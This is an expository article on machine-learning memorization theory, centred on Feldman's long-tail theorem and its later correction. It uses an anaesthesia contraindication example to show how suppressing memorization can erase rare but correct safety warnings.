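# Rare but correct safety examples in training data and the cost of suppressing memorization

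## What memorization is, and why a rare correct instruction resembles an error

A machine-learning model can answer a question correctly because many training examples share a pattern, or because one example contained the answer. Researchers call the second case memorization. It has a poor reputation because a model can also memorize private details and mistakes, and developers have several methods for reducing it. But training data also contain true statements, some of them about safety, that appear only once or twice and contradict the usual pattern. A model may only be able to learn them by memorizing them.

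### A warning and an error with the same count

An example from anaesthesia involves suxamethonium, a muscle relaxant that American doctors call succinylcholine. It acts within a minute and wears off in about ten, and doctors use it to paralyse a patient while they pass a breathing tube into the windpipe. O'Connell, Yeager and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of Succinylcholine and Rocuronium for Rapid Sequence Intubation*, describe it and rocuronium as the two drugs that emergency departments use most often for this purpose. It has become unusual in planned surgery, and Krönauer, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Muskelrelaxierung 2026*, a German review, call it obsolete for most planned operations. "Routine" use therefore now mostly means emergency use.

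A few patients must not receive suxamethonium because it can trigger malignant hyperthermia, a reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs in which muscle cells release calcium without control, the body overheats and the patient may die. In the Association of Anaesthetists' *Malignant hyperthermia 2020* (2020), Hopkins, Girard and colleagues state that patients at increased risk "must not be exposed" to suxamethonium or to the potent inhaled anaesthetics, and put UK mortality from the reaction at about 4%. The American label text in DrugCentral, an online drug database, also rules out suxamethonium for anyone with a personal or family history of the condition. Bohringer, Moua and Liu (2019) note in *Is There Still a Role for Succinylcholine in Contemporary Clinical Practice?* that rocuronium does not trigger the reaction.

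Nobody could guess this exception from ordinary cases. Susceptibility is genetic and usually causes no symptoms in daily life, according to the UKMHR web page *Symptoms and implications*. Efremova, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Malignant Hyperthermia Susceptibility*, estimate that about 1 person in 807 carries a well-established risk variant. The reaction itself is far rarer. Hopkins and colleagues cite estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 150,000 general anaesthetics. Some susceptible patients have several anaesthetics safely before one triggers the reaction.

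A training set might contain 10,002 short records. In 5,000 of them a doctor considers suxamethonium, in another 5,000 a doctor considers rocuronium, and all 10,000 are labeled "suitable". The other two records each describe a patient with a family history of malignant hyperthermia. One names suxamethonium, the other names rocuronium, and both are labeled "do not give". The suxamethonium warning is right, but the rocuronium warning is wrong, and a doctor who believed it would withhold a safe alternative from a patient who needs one.

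| Record | Times it appears | "Suitable" records for the same drug | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history, suxamethonium: do not give | 1 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Family history, rocuronium: do not give | 1 | 5,000 | No |

Swapping the names of the two drugs throughout this training set would leave it unchanged. A learner that works only from counts therefore has to treat the two warnings alike, dropping both if it follows the majority and keeping both if it fits every record. The routine records also count slightly against the correct warning. If the 5,000 suxamethonium patients resembled the general population, about six would carry a risk variant, and most or all of those six would have records that look normal.

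Real data can mislead more than this example does. O'Connell and colleagues studied roughly 30,000 emergency intubations and mention a single episode of malignant hyperthermia, which occurred in the rocuronium group. Inhaled anaesthetics can also cause the reaction, so rocuronium need not have caused this episode, but counting cases in those records would link the reaction to the wrong drug. An anaesthetist avoids the mistake by knowing how the drugs act, which the counts don't show.

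The suxamethonium warning is not really rare in written text. It appears in guidelines, on drug labels and in patient information, so it probably occurs many times in a large language model's training data. Here it stands in for warnings that somebody wrote down once. In this report, "safety case" means a rare but correct training example about safety. In engineering and AI governance, the phrase means a structured argument that a system is safe.

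### Measuring label memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Take a learning algorithm A, a training set S, and the example in position i, which has the input x_i and the training label y_i. The memorization score of that example is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

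h is the trained model, and S with the raised "\i" is the training set without example i. The score is the probability that the model gives example i its training label after training with the example, minus the same probability after training without it. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield different models. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

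Suppose that 93 of 100 models trained on all 10,002 records output "do not give" for the patient in the suxamethonium warning, but only 5 of 100 models trained without that record do. The score is 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88, so the models memorized the label. A routine record would score close to zero, because models trained without it would still learn the same answer from thousands of others. The false rocuronium warning would score about as high as the true one, because y_i is whatever label the training set contains, true or not.

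Computing the score exactly requires retraining for every example. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this prohibitive for modern datasets, so researchers use approximations that need less compute. They also needed a version for language models, because there a training example is a passage of text with no separate label. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the usual version, counterfactual memorization. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then compare how well a passage is predicted, on average, by the models trained with it and by the models trained without it.

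### Recitation, overfitting and common knowledge

Much writing about language models uses "memorization" to mean verbatim memorization, the exact reproduction of training text, which *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes as a prominent definition. Verbatim memorization and label memorization can each occur without the other. A model may answer that a susceptible patient should not get suxamethonium without being able to reproduce the sentence it learned this from. Another model may recite the sentence when a prompt supplies its opening words, but still recommend the drug when a doctor describes the patient in different terms.

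A word-for-word match also doesn't prove that the model stored the text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), the language model OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions from its training data almost verbatim. A reference model, used to show what is predictable without those training samples, completed 1.2%. Code is repetitive, so a good guess often matches the original. Only 0.5% of the functions passed a stricter test, which required OLMo-3-32B to reproduce the function and the reference model to fail.

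Verbatim memorization also needs substantial repetition, according to *Position* (2026), which surveys research on how models change during training. It adds that apparent cases of recall after one exposure are often reconstructions of templates or frequent phrases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) lists duplication, model size and length of training as the main factors, though it also cites work in which models did reproduce rare examples. A model is therefore unlikely to recite a sentence it saw only once, whereas the standard case of label memorization involves a label that appears once. Findings about one kind of memorization can't be assumed to apply to the other.

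Overfitting, by contrast, is a property of the whole model, which does much better on its training data than on new data. Feldman shows that the average memorization score equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A wide gap does not necessarily mean that memorization did harm, however. Suppose one model scores 99% on its training data and 80% on new data, and a second model, trained with a method that discourages memorization, scores 85% and 78%. The first model is better because it is more accurate on new data, even though its gap is 19 points and the second model's is 7.

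If 3,000 documents carry the suxamethonium warning, deleting one changes nothing, so each has a memorization score near zero even though the model has learned the fact well. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a definition for text that counts the number k of training examples containing a string that someone can extract from the model. A string with a large k may be common knowledge, such as a city's postal code, while one with a very small k could be a private person's phone number or a warning that only one hospital wrote down.

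### The long tail, and two kinds of isolated example

Feldman describes each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar examples that share a label. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, camera angle and whether the bird is in foliage or in the sky. These groups need not match categories that a person would name, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. A few subpopulations are large and a great many are tiny. Together, the tiny ones form the long tail, which makes up a sizeable share of many datasets.

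A singleton is the only example from its subpopulation in the training set. Whether it is worth learning depends on how common that subpopulation is in the world. Feldman calls a singleton atypical if its subpopulation has a frequency around 1/n, where n is the size of the training set. In a training set of 10,000 patient records, that is about one patient in 10,000. Similar patients will appear again when the model is used, so learning the label improves accuracy. An outlier comes from a subpopulation so rare that learning it barely changes average accuracy.

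A single record cannot show how common its subpopulation is. A subpopulation of one patient in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 records, but if there are a hundred such subpopulations, on average one of them will appear. Its single record cannot be distinguished by count from the single record of a one-in-10,000 subpopulation. Feldman's proof that accurate learning on long-tailed data requires memorization starts from this problem.

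Feldman measures the value of an example by its effect on average accuracy, which counts every wrong answer equally. By that measure, a contraindication (a reason not to give a drug) that applies to one patient in a million is an outlier and hardly worth learning, even though missing it could harm that patient.

Label noise, meaning wrong labels or wrong answers in the training data, is a further complication, but mainly where similar examples are scarce. Suppose the example had another false record, which says "do not give" for suxamethonium in a healthy adult with no family history. Thousands of nearly identical records contradict it, so a learner can infer the right label from these neighbours. Feldman notes that memorizing the wrong label is then unnecessary and can do harm. The false rocuronium warning has no such neighbours, because no other record pairs that drug with that family history.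 Feldman adds that in most benchmark datasets the wrong labels fall mainly on relatively atypical examples, which have few neighbours.

Li and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse three things: class imbalance, where a whole label is rare; atypical examples, which are valid but unusual within their class; and noise. In their set of lobster photographs, a lobster against a cluttered background is atypical, and a crab labeled "lobster" is noise. Better feature learning helps with the atypical lobster, but the crab photograph has to be relabeled. People who confuse the three may filter out good rare examples as outliers. The anaesthetic records contain all three. "Do not give" is a rare label with two examples, one atypical but correct and the other noise. Giving the rare label more weight in training, a common remedy for class imbalance, would strengthen the warning and the error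 equally.

### Why people want less memorization, and why some want more

Attempts to control what a model learns from its data often use four kinds of method. Regularization is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting individual examples closely. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by no more than a limit set by two numbers, epsilon and delta. Pruning removes weights, neurons or attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another) from a trained network. Filtering removes or corrects suspect examples before or during training.

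Only filtering is meant to account for whether an example is true. Differential privacy limits label memorization especially directly, because the memorization score compares training with and without one record. A small epsilon and delta therefore put a low upper bound on the score, as Li and colleagues show, and the bound is the same for true and false records.

One reason to want less memorization is privacy. Feldman gives medical records and private communication as examples of training data that a model should not expose, and an attacker may be able to tell from a model's behaviour that a particular person's record was in the training set. Another reason is copying. Zhang and Emami (2026) note in *Memory Dial* that language models can reproduce copyrighted text and personal information, and can score misleadingly well on tests whose questions were in their training data.

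*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 10% label noise. The researchers trained an image-recognition network with a regularizer that penalizes the ability to predict random labels. Accuracy fell on the wrongly labelled training images and stayed high on the correctly labelled ones, and accuracy on new images peaked at one strong setting of the regularizer. This is good evidence that a regularizer can reduce the memorization of errors, but weaker evidence that it spares rare correct examples, because an average over all the correctly labelled images could hide a loss among the few unusual ones.

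Zhang and Emami list uses that require exact recall: sacred texts, standard legal clauses, technical specifications, rare patterns in endangered languages, and medical language such as dosage instructions and warnings. A hospital would want a model to memorize doses verbatim, or nearly so, because an approximate pattern can produce the wrong dose. Krönauer and colleagues list an intubating dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for the muscle relaxant atracurium, and 0.1 for the closely related cisatracurium. A model that filled in the second number by analogy with the first would recommend five times the right dose.

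The motives can conflict in a single record. Suppose the only mention of a drug warning in a dataset is in a hospital's note about a named patient with a rare genetic condition. The patient has good reason to want no trace of the note in the model, but the warning could protect the next patient with that condition. A method that limits the influence of the whole record also limits the influence of the warning, even though the warning itself is not private.

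## The proof that accurate learning on rare cases requires memorization

Limiting the influence of single records lowers accuracy only if those records contain information that a model needs and cannot learn from the rest of the data. Feldman formalized this condition in a theorem that quantifies the accuracy lost for every example that a learner sees once and still gets wrong. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026), in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*, found a mistake in the proof and showed that the theorem is false in its general form. The main argument and Feldman's numerical examples still hold after the correction.

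### The model

The basic model has N kinds of case, each with one correct label. One kind might be "family history of malignant hyperthermia, suxamethonium proposed", with the label "do not give". In this simple version, cases of the same kind are identical. The training set contains n records, each made up of a kind picked at random according to its frequency and the label for that kind. The learner must then label new cases from the same source.

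The learner does not know how common any kind is. Feldman models this with a list of possible frequencies, called a prior, by picking a value at random from the list for each kind and then rescaling the values to add up to one. A learner may know the list, and so know that a few kinds are common and thousands are rare, without knowing which are which.

A separate random draw assigns the labels, which may follow a strong pattern, a weak one or none. Memorization matters when a learner that has never seen a kind of example can do little better than guess its label. This happens if the labels follow no pattern or follow one that no practical algorithm can find. Feldman gives the example of pseudo-random functions, which a program can compute quickly but look random to any learner with limited computing time.

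Feldman scores a learner by its average error over all these random choices, and compares that error with that of the best possible learner given the same data. Even the best learner has to guess about kinds missing from its training data, so a perfect model would be the wrong standard. The averaging matters because a guarantee for every possible set of frequencies would have to cover the case in which all N kinds are equally common. In that case, if N is far larger than n, almost every new case is unfamiliar, and all learners do about equally badly however they use their data.

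### The price of a missed singleton

A learner's error is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's frequency multiplied by the chance that the learner mislabels it. The learner doesn't know the true frequencies, but its training data imply an expected frequency, q, for each kind. Because the model draws frequencies and labels independently, the expected error is the sum of q times the chance of a wrong answer.

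Assume for now that every training label is correct. When a kind appears in the training data, the best learner repeats the label it saw and makes no mistake. When a kind does not appear, the best learner picks the most likely label given everything else, and no other learner can do better. A learner that mislabels a kind from its training data therefore falls behind the best learner by q and cannot make up the loss elsewhere.

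The remaining step is to find q for a kind that appeared exactly once. Feldman's answer is a quantity called τ₁:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and E is the average over possible frequencies. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once in n records with probability nα(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula averages α, weighting each frequency by this probability (the factor n cancels), so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once.

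Feldman's Theorem 2.3 then says, for singletons:

$$\mathrm{error}(A)\;\geq\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ mislabels}\right]$$

A is any learning algorithm and "opt" is the error of the best one. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on. The best learner does not need the prior, because it just repeats the label for any kind it has seen.

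### Atypical cases and outliers in one dataset

Feldman works through a prior with only two frequencies. It has n/2 values of 1/n and n²/2 values of 1/n², so half of all cases belong to atypical kinds and half to outliers. The numbers for a training set of 10,000 records are as follows.

| | Atypical kinds | Outlier kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
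| Share of all cases | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons in the training set | about 1,840 | about 5,000 |
| Accuracy lost by mislabeling all of those singletons | 18.4 percentage points | 0.005 percentage points |

A kind with frequency 1/n has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, which gives 0.18n atypical singletons. Each outlier kind is very unlikely to appear at all, but there are so many that about 0.5n appear exactly once. A singleton therefore has a 27% chance of being atypical. This makes τ₁ about 0.27/n, or 1 in 37,000.

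Almost all the benefit of memorization comes from 1,840 records, but the learner cannot tell them from the other 5,000, which are outliers, because every one of these records has a count of one and the kinds have no features that hint at their frequency. If the learner mislabels n/2 of the singletons without being able to choose which, it loses 0.27/n × n/2, or more than 13 percentage points of accuracy. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore all 5,000 outliers and lose almost nothing, but without that knowledge it has to memorize thousands of useless labels to be sure of getting the useful ones.

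In this example, a kind that appears twice is almost certainly atypical rather than an outlier. The same training set should contain about 920 atypical kinds that appear exactly twice, but only 0.25 outlier kinds on average. The two are therefore hard to tell apart only when a kind appears once.

With two equally likely labels, a learner that guessed on every singleton would be right half the time and lose about 9 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best learner would be wrong on 34% of new cases, because 68% of them belong to kinds it never saw, where it can only guess. That 68% matches the share of training records that are singletons. This follows a general rule, the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the fraction of training samples that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that a new example was not in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies this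 rule to arbitrary facts in language models.

Older theory would have led developers to memorize too little here. Two standard tools for bounding a model's error on new data are Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and stability, which measures how much one record changes the predictions. Neither accounts for the prior on frequencies, so a bound built on them must hold even if every singleton is an outlier, in which case fitting singletons gains nothing. Feldman shows that a developer who chose how much to memorize by minimizing such a bound would fit no singletons.

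The two-frequency prior is artificial, but a Zipf distribution gives a similar result. In a Zipf distribution, the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Many collections of text and images come close to this shape. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 records, about 17% of the records are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n, five times the frequency of the rarest kind. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best learner's, which is about 15%. With two labels, the difference is 4 points and the best learner's error rate is 8.5%.

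### The mistake in the proof

Feldman's τ₁ uses only the fact that a kind appeared once. A learner also sees how often every other kind appeared. Frequencies have to add up to one, so those counts can carry information about the singleton.

Assylbekov and Takhanov's counterexample has three kinds, three records and a prior with the values 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If all three kinds appear once, symmetry makes each expected frequency 1/3. If one kind appears once and another twice, the singleton's expected frequency is about 0.3302. τ₁ is a weighted average of the two, about 0.3317. If a learner fits everything except the singleton in the second case, each of its mistakes adds about 0.3302 to its expected error, which is less than the theorem requires.

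The gap is small in this example but can be much larger under other priors. Assylbekov and Takhanov construct a sequence of priors, one for each even n, for which the theorem overstates the error added by not memorizing. The factor of overstatement exceeds 1,200 at 32 records and grows exponentially with n, so no constant correction can fix the general statement. In this construction, the learner errs only on datasets that become less likely as n grows, and both the claimed and the actual added error shrink towards zero. The 
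construction disproves a claim about all learners and all priors, but it has little bearing on a typical dataset with a long tail.

Undoing Feldman's last step and weighting each mistake by q, the expected frequency given all the counts, corrects the bound. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that the bound is then exact. They also show that τ₁ remains correct as an average, in that multiplying it by the expected number of singletons gives the expected share of future cases that belong to singleton kinds. Feldman's inequality therefore still holds for a learner that mislabels a fixed share of the singletons in every dataset, because its mistakes are not concentrated in the datasets where they add less error. The two-frequency and Zipf figures remain correct because they describe such learners.

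Assylbekov and Takhanov leave open whether the inequality holds on a Zipf distribution for learners that err more selectively. Such a learner would have to concentrate its errors on datasets whose other counts imply that the singletons are worth less than usual. Ordinary regularization has no obvious way to do this, but nobody has proved a bound that covers every case.

### Wrong labels

So far we have assumed that every training label is correct. Feldman's Theorem 2.4 allows for errors by multiplying the penalty for each missed singleton by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If the alternative is more likely, the margin is zero. (The definition in Feldman's paper has "min", but this reading requires "max".) Fitting a singleton is the best policy only when its label is more likely to be correct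 than any other label.

This condition can hold even when many labels are wrong. In one noise model that Feldman considers, each label is kept with probability κ and otherwise replaced with a random one. The margin for a singleton is then at least κ when the labels are unguessable. If a fifth of the labels are replaced, failing to fit a singleton still adds at least 80% as much expected error as it would with clean labels. The best learner therefore memorizes the wrong labels along with the right ones, because it cannot tell them apart.

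Memorizing a wrong label brings no benefit when a subpopulation has many examples, because the right label can be learned from the others. The theorem about noisy labels therefore covers only singletons.

Li and colleagues list a low noise rate among the theory's assumptions, but the relevant rate is the one among singletons, which can be much higher than the overall rate. In the Zipf example, 17% of the records are singletons. If every labeling error fell on a singleton, an overall error rate of 2% would mean that about 12% of singletons had wrong labels, and fitting them would still help. An overall error rate of 10% would raise that figure to 59%, and with two possible labels, a singleton's label would be wrong more often than right.

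Memorizing rare warnings is harder to justify, because they contradict the common pattern. Suppose that 1% of unfamiliar combinations of drug and condition are dangerous, and that clerical mistakes flip 2% of all labels. Among 10,000 such combinations, each recorded once, the data will contain about 98 correct warnings and 198 false ones. Each warning then has a 33% chance of being right, so its margin is zero, and the learner with the best average accuracy ignores all 296. If mistakes flipped only 0.5% of labels, there would be about 100 correct warnings and 50 false ones, and the best learner would memorize every warning. The two counts are equal when the error rate is 1%, the same as the share of combinations that are dangerous. Feldman's argument supports memorizing a rare warning only when errors that look like warnings are rarer than true warnings, which is a stricter condition than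 low noise in general.

In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) find that whether memorization helps also depends on noise and prior knowledge in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They study models with at least as many weights as training examples. Unlike Feldman's score, their definition of memorization is a training error far below the variance of the noise. Training error is zero if the model reproduces every training value and equals the noise variance if the model fits none of the noise. They derive two noise thresholds from what the learner knows about the weights in advance. A model has to memorize to predict as well as possible when the noise is below the lower threshold, but fitting the training data too closely makes predictions worse when the noise is above the upper one.

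For a learner with no special knowledge, twice as many weights as examples and a signal with variance 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the noise has variance 0.1, the best predictor has a training error between 9% and 17% of the noise, so it reproduces most of the noise along with the signal. If the noise has variance 4, the training error is between 80% and 89% of the noise. Prior knowledge of a simple structure, for instance that only a few weights matter, moves the lower threshold towards zero, so memorization is necessary only when the data are almost free of noise. Cheng and Barber find no simple rule for noise levels between the two thresholds.

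### Learners that cannot memorize

The theorem shows how much failing to fit an example adds to a model's expected error, and the memorization score connects fitting to memorizing. The score is the chance that a model gives an example its training label when the example is in the data, minus the chance that it does so when the example is left out. If the rest of the data do not predict the label, a model can fit the example reliably only if the score is high.

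Feldman calls a learner γ-memorization-limited if its score never exceeds γ, for any example in any dataset. Take ten equally likely labels with no pattern, and let γ be 0.5. Without the example, the model guesses the label correctly 10% of the time, so with the example it is right at most 60% of the time and wrong at least 40% of the time. Corollary 4.6 in Feldman's paper charges for that remainder:

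$$\text{cost}\;\geq\;\tau_1\times\text{expected singletons}\times\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}-\gamma\right)$$

This form applies to clean data with m equally likely labels. The general version replaces 1/m with the probability of the most likely label given the other records, and multiplies each term by the confidence margin.

Feldman argues that regularization and model compression limit memorization in roughly this way. A regularized learner weighs the gain from fitting one more label against the extra complexity that it needs, and leaves the label unfitted if the complexity costs more. Feldman calls this account somewhat simplistic, and it does not yield a value of γ for any particular regularizer. Differential privacy does yield a limit that one can calculate. Theorem 4.8 states that, averaged over the possible labels, a private learner fits an example with probability at most

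$$e^{\varepsilon}\cdot p+\delta$$

where p is the probability of the likeliest label given the rest of the data. With ten equally likely labels, an epsilon of about 1.8 and a negligible delta, the bound is 60%, the same as for γ = 0.5. The theorem needs only a weak kind of privacy, which protects the label but not the rest of the record, and which applies even if the learner releases only a single prediction.

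The bound weakens quickly as epsilon grows. With ten labels, it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out once epsilon passes 2.3. With two labels, this happens at 0.7. Repetition also weakens the bound, because a guarantee of epsilon for one record becomes k times epsilon for k records. At an epsilon of 0.5 and with ten labels, a learner can fit a kind that appears once at most 16% of the time. The limit is 74% for a kind that appears four times, and the bound sets no limit for one that appears five times. A warning that occurs in a handful of records is thus much easier to keep than one that occurs in a single record. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) later showed theoretically that private learners that are accurate overall on long-tailed data cannot also achieve higher accuracy on minority subpopulations.

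A limit on memorization can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers two groups of people, each with 5,000 kinds of case in a Zipf distribution, ten possible labels and no errors in the data. The larger group supplies 50,000 training examples and the smaller one 10,000. A limit of γ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller. Even without the limit, the best learner has an error of 11.3% on the smaller group, compared with 1.8% on the larger.

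| Group | Kinds of case | Training examples | Best possible error | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small group | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large group with more varied cases | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The last row shows that a group can lose more accuracy without being smaller. Accuracy falls about twice as much for patients with more varied conditions as for the first group, although both groups have the same number of records. Feldman suggests evening out these losses by regularizing some groups less than others, or by giving them a looser privacy guarantee if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk.

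Assylbekov and Takhanov point out that Corollary 4.6 and the accuracy bound in Theorem 4.8 both rely on the faulty step, so each needs a separate justification. In the group example, the labels have no pattern, so the limit forces an average error of at least 40% on every singleton, whatever the rest of the dataset looks like. The learner therefore cannot confine its mistakes on singletons to datasets where they add little to its overall error, and the figures in the table hold.

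### From identical cases to similar ones

Real cases, such as patient records, rarely match in every detail, so a model's answer on a training example has almost no direct effect on its future accuracy. Feldman notes that one could alter any learner to mislabel exactly the examples in its training set with almost no effect on its accuracy on new data. The argument therefore requires a link between a training example and other members of its subpopulation.

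Feldman calls this link subpopulation coupling and measures it with a number λ between 0 and 1. The probability that the model's answer falls in any given set can differ by at most 1 − λ between the training example and a random member of the same subpopulation. At λ = 1, the model's answers have the same distribution for both. At λ = 0.8, a model that always mislabels the training example must also mislabel at least 80% of the subpopulation, so the resulting error is at most a fifth smaller than at λ = 1.

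Feldman's theorem for subpopulations multiplies the error added for each mislabeled training example by λ. The definition supports this when the model mislabels the example every time, but the guaranteed error is lower when it does so only sometimes. If λ is 0.8 and the model mislabels the example half the time, its error on the rest of the subpopulation could be as low as 30%, where multiplication would give 40%. This makes little difference when λ is close to 1. The mistake about τ₁ also carries over to this theorem, as Assylbekov and Takhanov show for the special case where each subpopulation is a single point.

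The strength of the coupling depends on the learner and the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has λ = 1 if the members of each subpopulation are closer to each other than to any outsider. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, provided that different subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. The example that meets this condition uses on the order of n² dimensions for n records, which would be 100 million for 10,000 records. For deep networks, Feldman offers only an analogy, based on some properties they share with both methods. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023), Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues built a version for continuous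 data, in which each subpopulation is a cloud of points around a centre. In their setting, the advantage of nonlinear models over linear ones shrinks as the tail gets shorter.

For a language model, coupling is probably the most doubtful step in the argument. Suppose a model learns from one hospital note that a certain drug is dangerous for patients with a certain condition. If it answers correctly only when a question resembles the wording of the note, λ is low and memorizing the note does little to help the next patient. The argument applies in full only if the answer carries over to other descriptions of the same problem. It does not require the model to store the note itself, because memorizing labels does not in general require memorizing the data points, as *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also observes.

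### When singletons are worth little

The value of memorizing singletons depends on how much of the long tail has frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of cases whose kinds have frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. If a fifth of all cases fall in that range, τ₁ is at least 0.04/n. If there is a wide gap around 1/n, memorizing singletons barely improves accuracy, however many there are. For example, if half of all cases belong to kinds more common than 1 in 400 and the other half to kinds rarer than 1 in 200 million, nearly half the records in a sample of 10,000 would be singletons. By Feldman's Lemma 2.7, a learner that mislabeled all of them would still lose at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

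The range of frequencies at which memorization helps changes as the training set grows. A condition that affects one patient in a million is an outlier in a set of 10,000 records but atypical in a set of a million. By Feldman's measure, then, whether a rare warning is worth memorizing depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the warning.

The examples must also be isolated, meaning that the learner cannot work out their labels from other examples. This assumption is too strong for some medical warnings, which a learner could infer from patterns such as a drug's chemical family. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes another way that examples can lose their isolation, in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise added to the training images. A little noise leaves the subpopulations separate, so a rare image is still isolated, but heavy noise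 makes them overlap. No example is then isolated, and in principle the model does not need to memorize any.

The premise that matters most for safety is that every mistake counts equally, so missing a one-in-a-million contraindication lowers accuracy by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If the only record of a lethal case is among the 10,000, a learner that fits every singleton will fit that one too, but only because it cannot distinguish the case from more common ones. If the developers then used a much larger database to identify which singletons were true outliers and trained the model to ignore them, average accuracy would hardly change, but the model would no longer fit the lethal case. The theorem gives no reason to object to this, because the objection depends on weighing mistakes by the harm they do.

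## How much must be stored, and when rare cases can be inferred instead

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, and the label on a drug warning may take only one bit, "suitable" or "do not give". The theorem leaves open whether a model can keep that bit without the rest of the patient's record. If it cannot, a method that removes the patient's incidental details may remove the warning too. Later work addresses this question by measuring how much information about its training data an accurate model must contain.

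### Irrelevant details that an accurate model must keep

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, construct prediction tasks in which every sufficiently accurate learner has to encode most of the content of many training examples, including content that is useless for the task. They measure this with conditional mutual information:

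$$I(X;M\mid P)=H(X\mid P)-H(X\mid M,P)$$

X is the training set, M is the trained model and P is a full description of the population the data came from. H stands for entropy, the average number of bits needed to write something down. The first term is the number of bits an observer who knows P needs to write down the training set, and the second is the number needed after the observer also inspects the model. Suppose the training set contains a random ten-digit phone number, which takes about 33 bits. If the model narrows the number to 1,000 possibilities, 10 bits remain, and the mutual information is the difference, 23 bits.

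One of the tasks, next-symbol prediction, is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a reference string of d random bits. A training example gives the subpopulation's number and the start of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. Noise flips each bit, including the label, with a fixed probability. At test time the model receives a new noisy start of the string and must predict the next bit.

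For a subpopulation with one training example, the learner has a single noisy copy of part of the reference string. The test may cover any position, so the learner has to store every bit. Some of those bits are wrong, but the learner has no second copy to compare them with, so it stores the errors too. An observer who knows the reference strings could identify most of the errors from the model.

The proof models learning as a game. Alice sees one training example, a string of bits, and sends Bob a message, which corresponds to the trained model. Bob sees only the message and the test question, and must name the next bit. If he can do this for almost every position in Alice's string, the message must contain almost the whole string.

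With 10,000 equally common subpopulations, 10,000 examples, strings of 1,000 bits and a 10% chance that each bit is flipped, about 3,700 examples are singletons. The pattern of errors in them amounts to roughly 860,000 bits. The best possible learner produces a model with at least 730,000 bits of information specific to its training set, by Brown and colleagues' Theorem 3.2. The gap becomes negligible as the strings get longer.

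The theorem applies only to learners whose error is very close to the minimum. In this example, it guarantees nothing once a learner's error is about one percentage point above the minimum, whereas ignoring every singleton would add about six points. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that stores far less and has slightly higher error.

The second task Brown and colleagues study is clustering. Each example is a list of d yes/no features. Each cluster fixes the values of a small random subset of them, and the rest are coin flips. If a learner has only one example from a cluster (a singleton), it cannot distinguish the fixed features from the coin flips. They prove that an accurate model must contain a constant fraction of the singletons' bits, and they conjecture that it must contain nearly all of them. Given the clusters in advance, a learner could produce an exponentially smaller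 model.

Brown and colleagues separately tested whether anyone could extract the data in practice, which mutual information does not show. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks on artificial clustering data. An attacker who could only query the models recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

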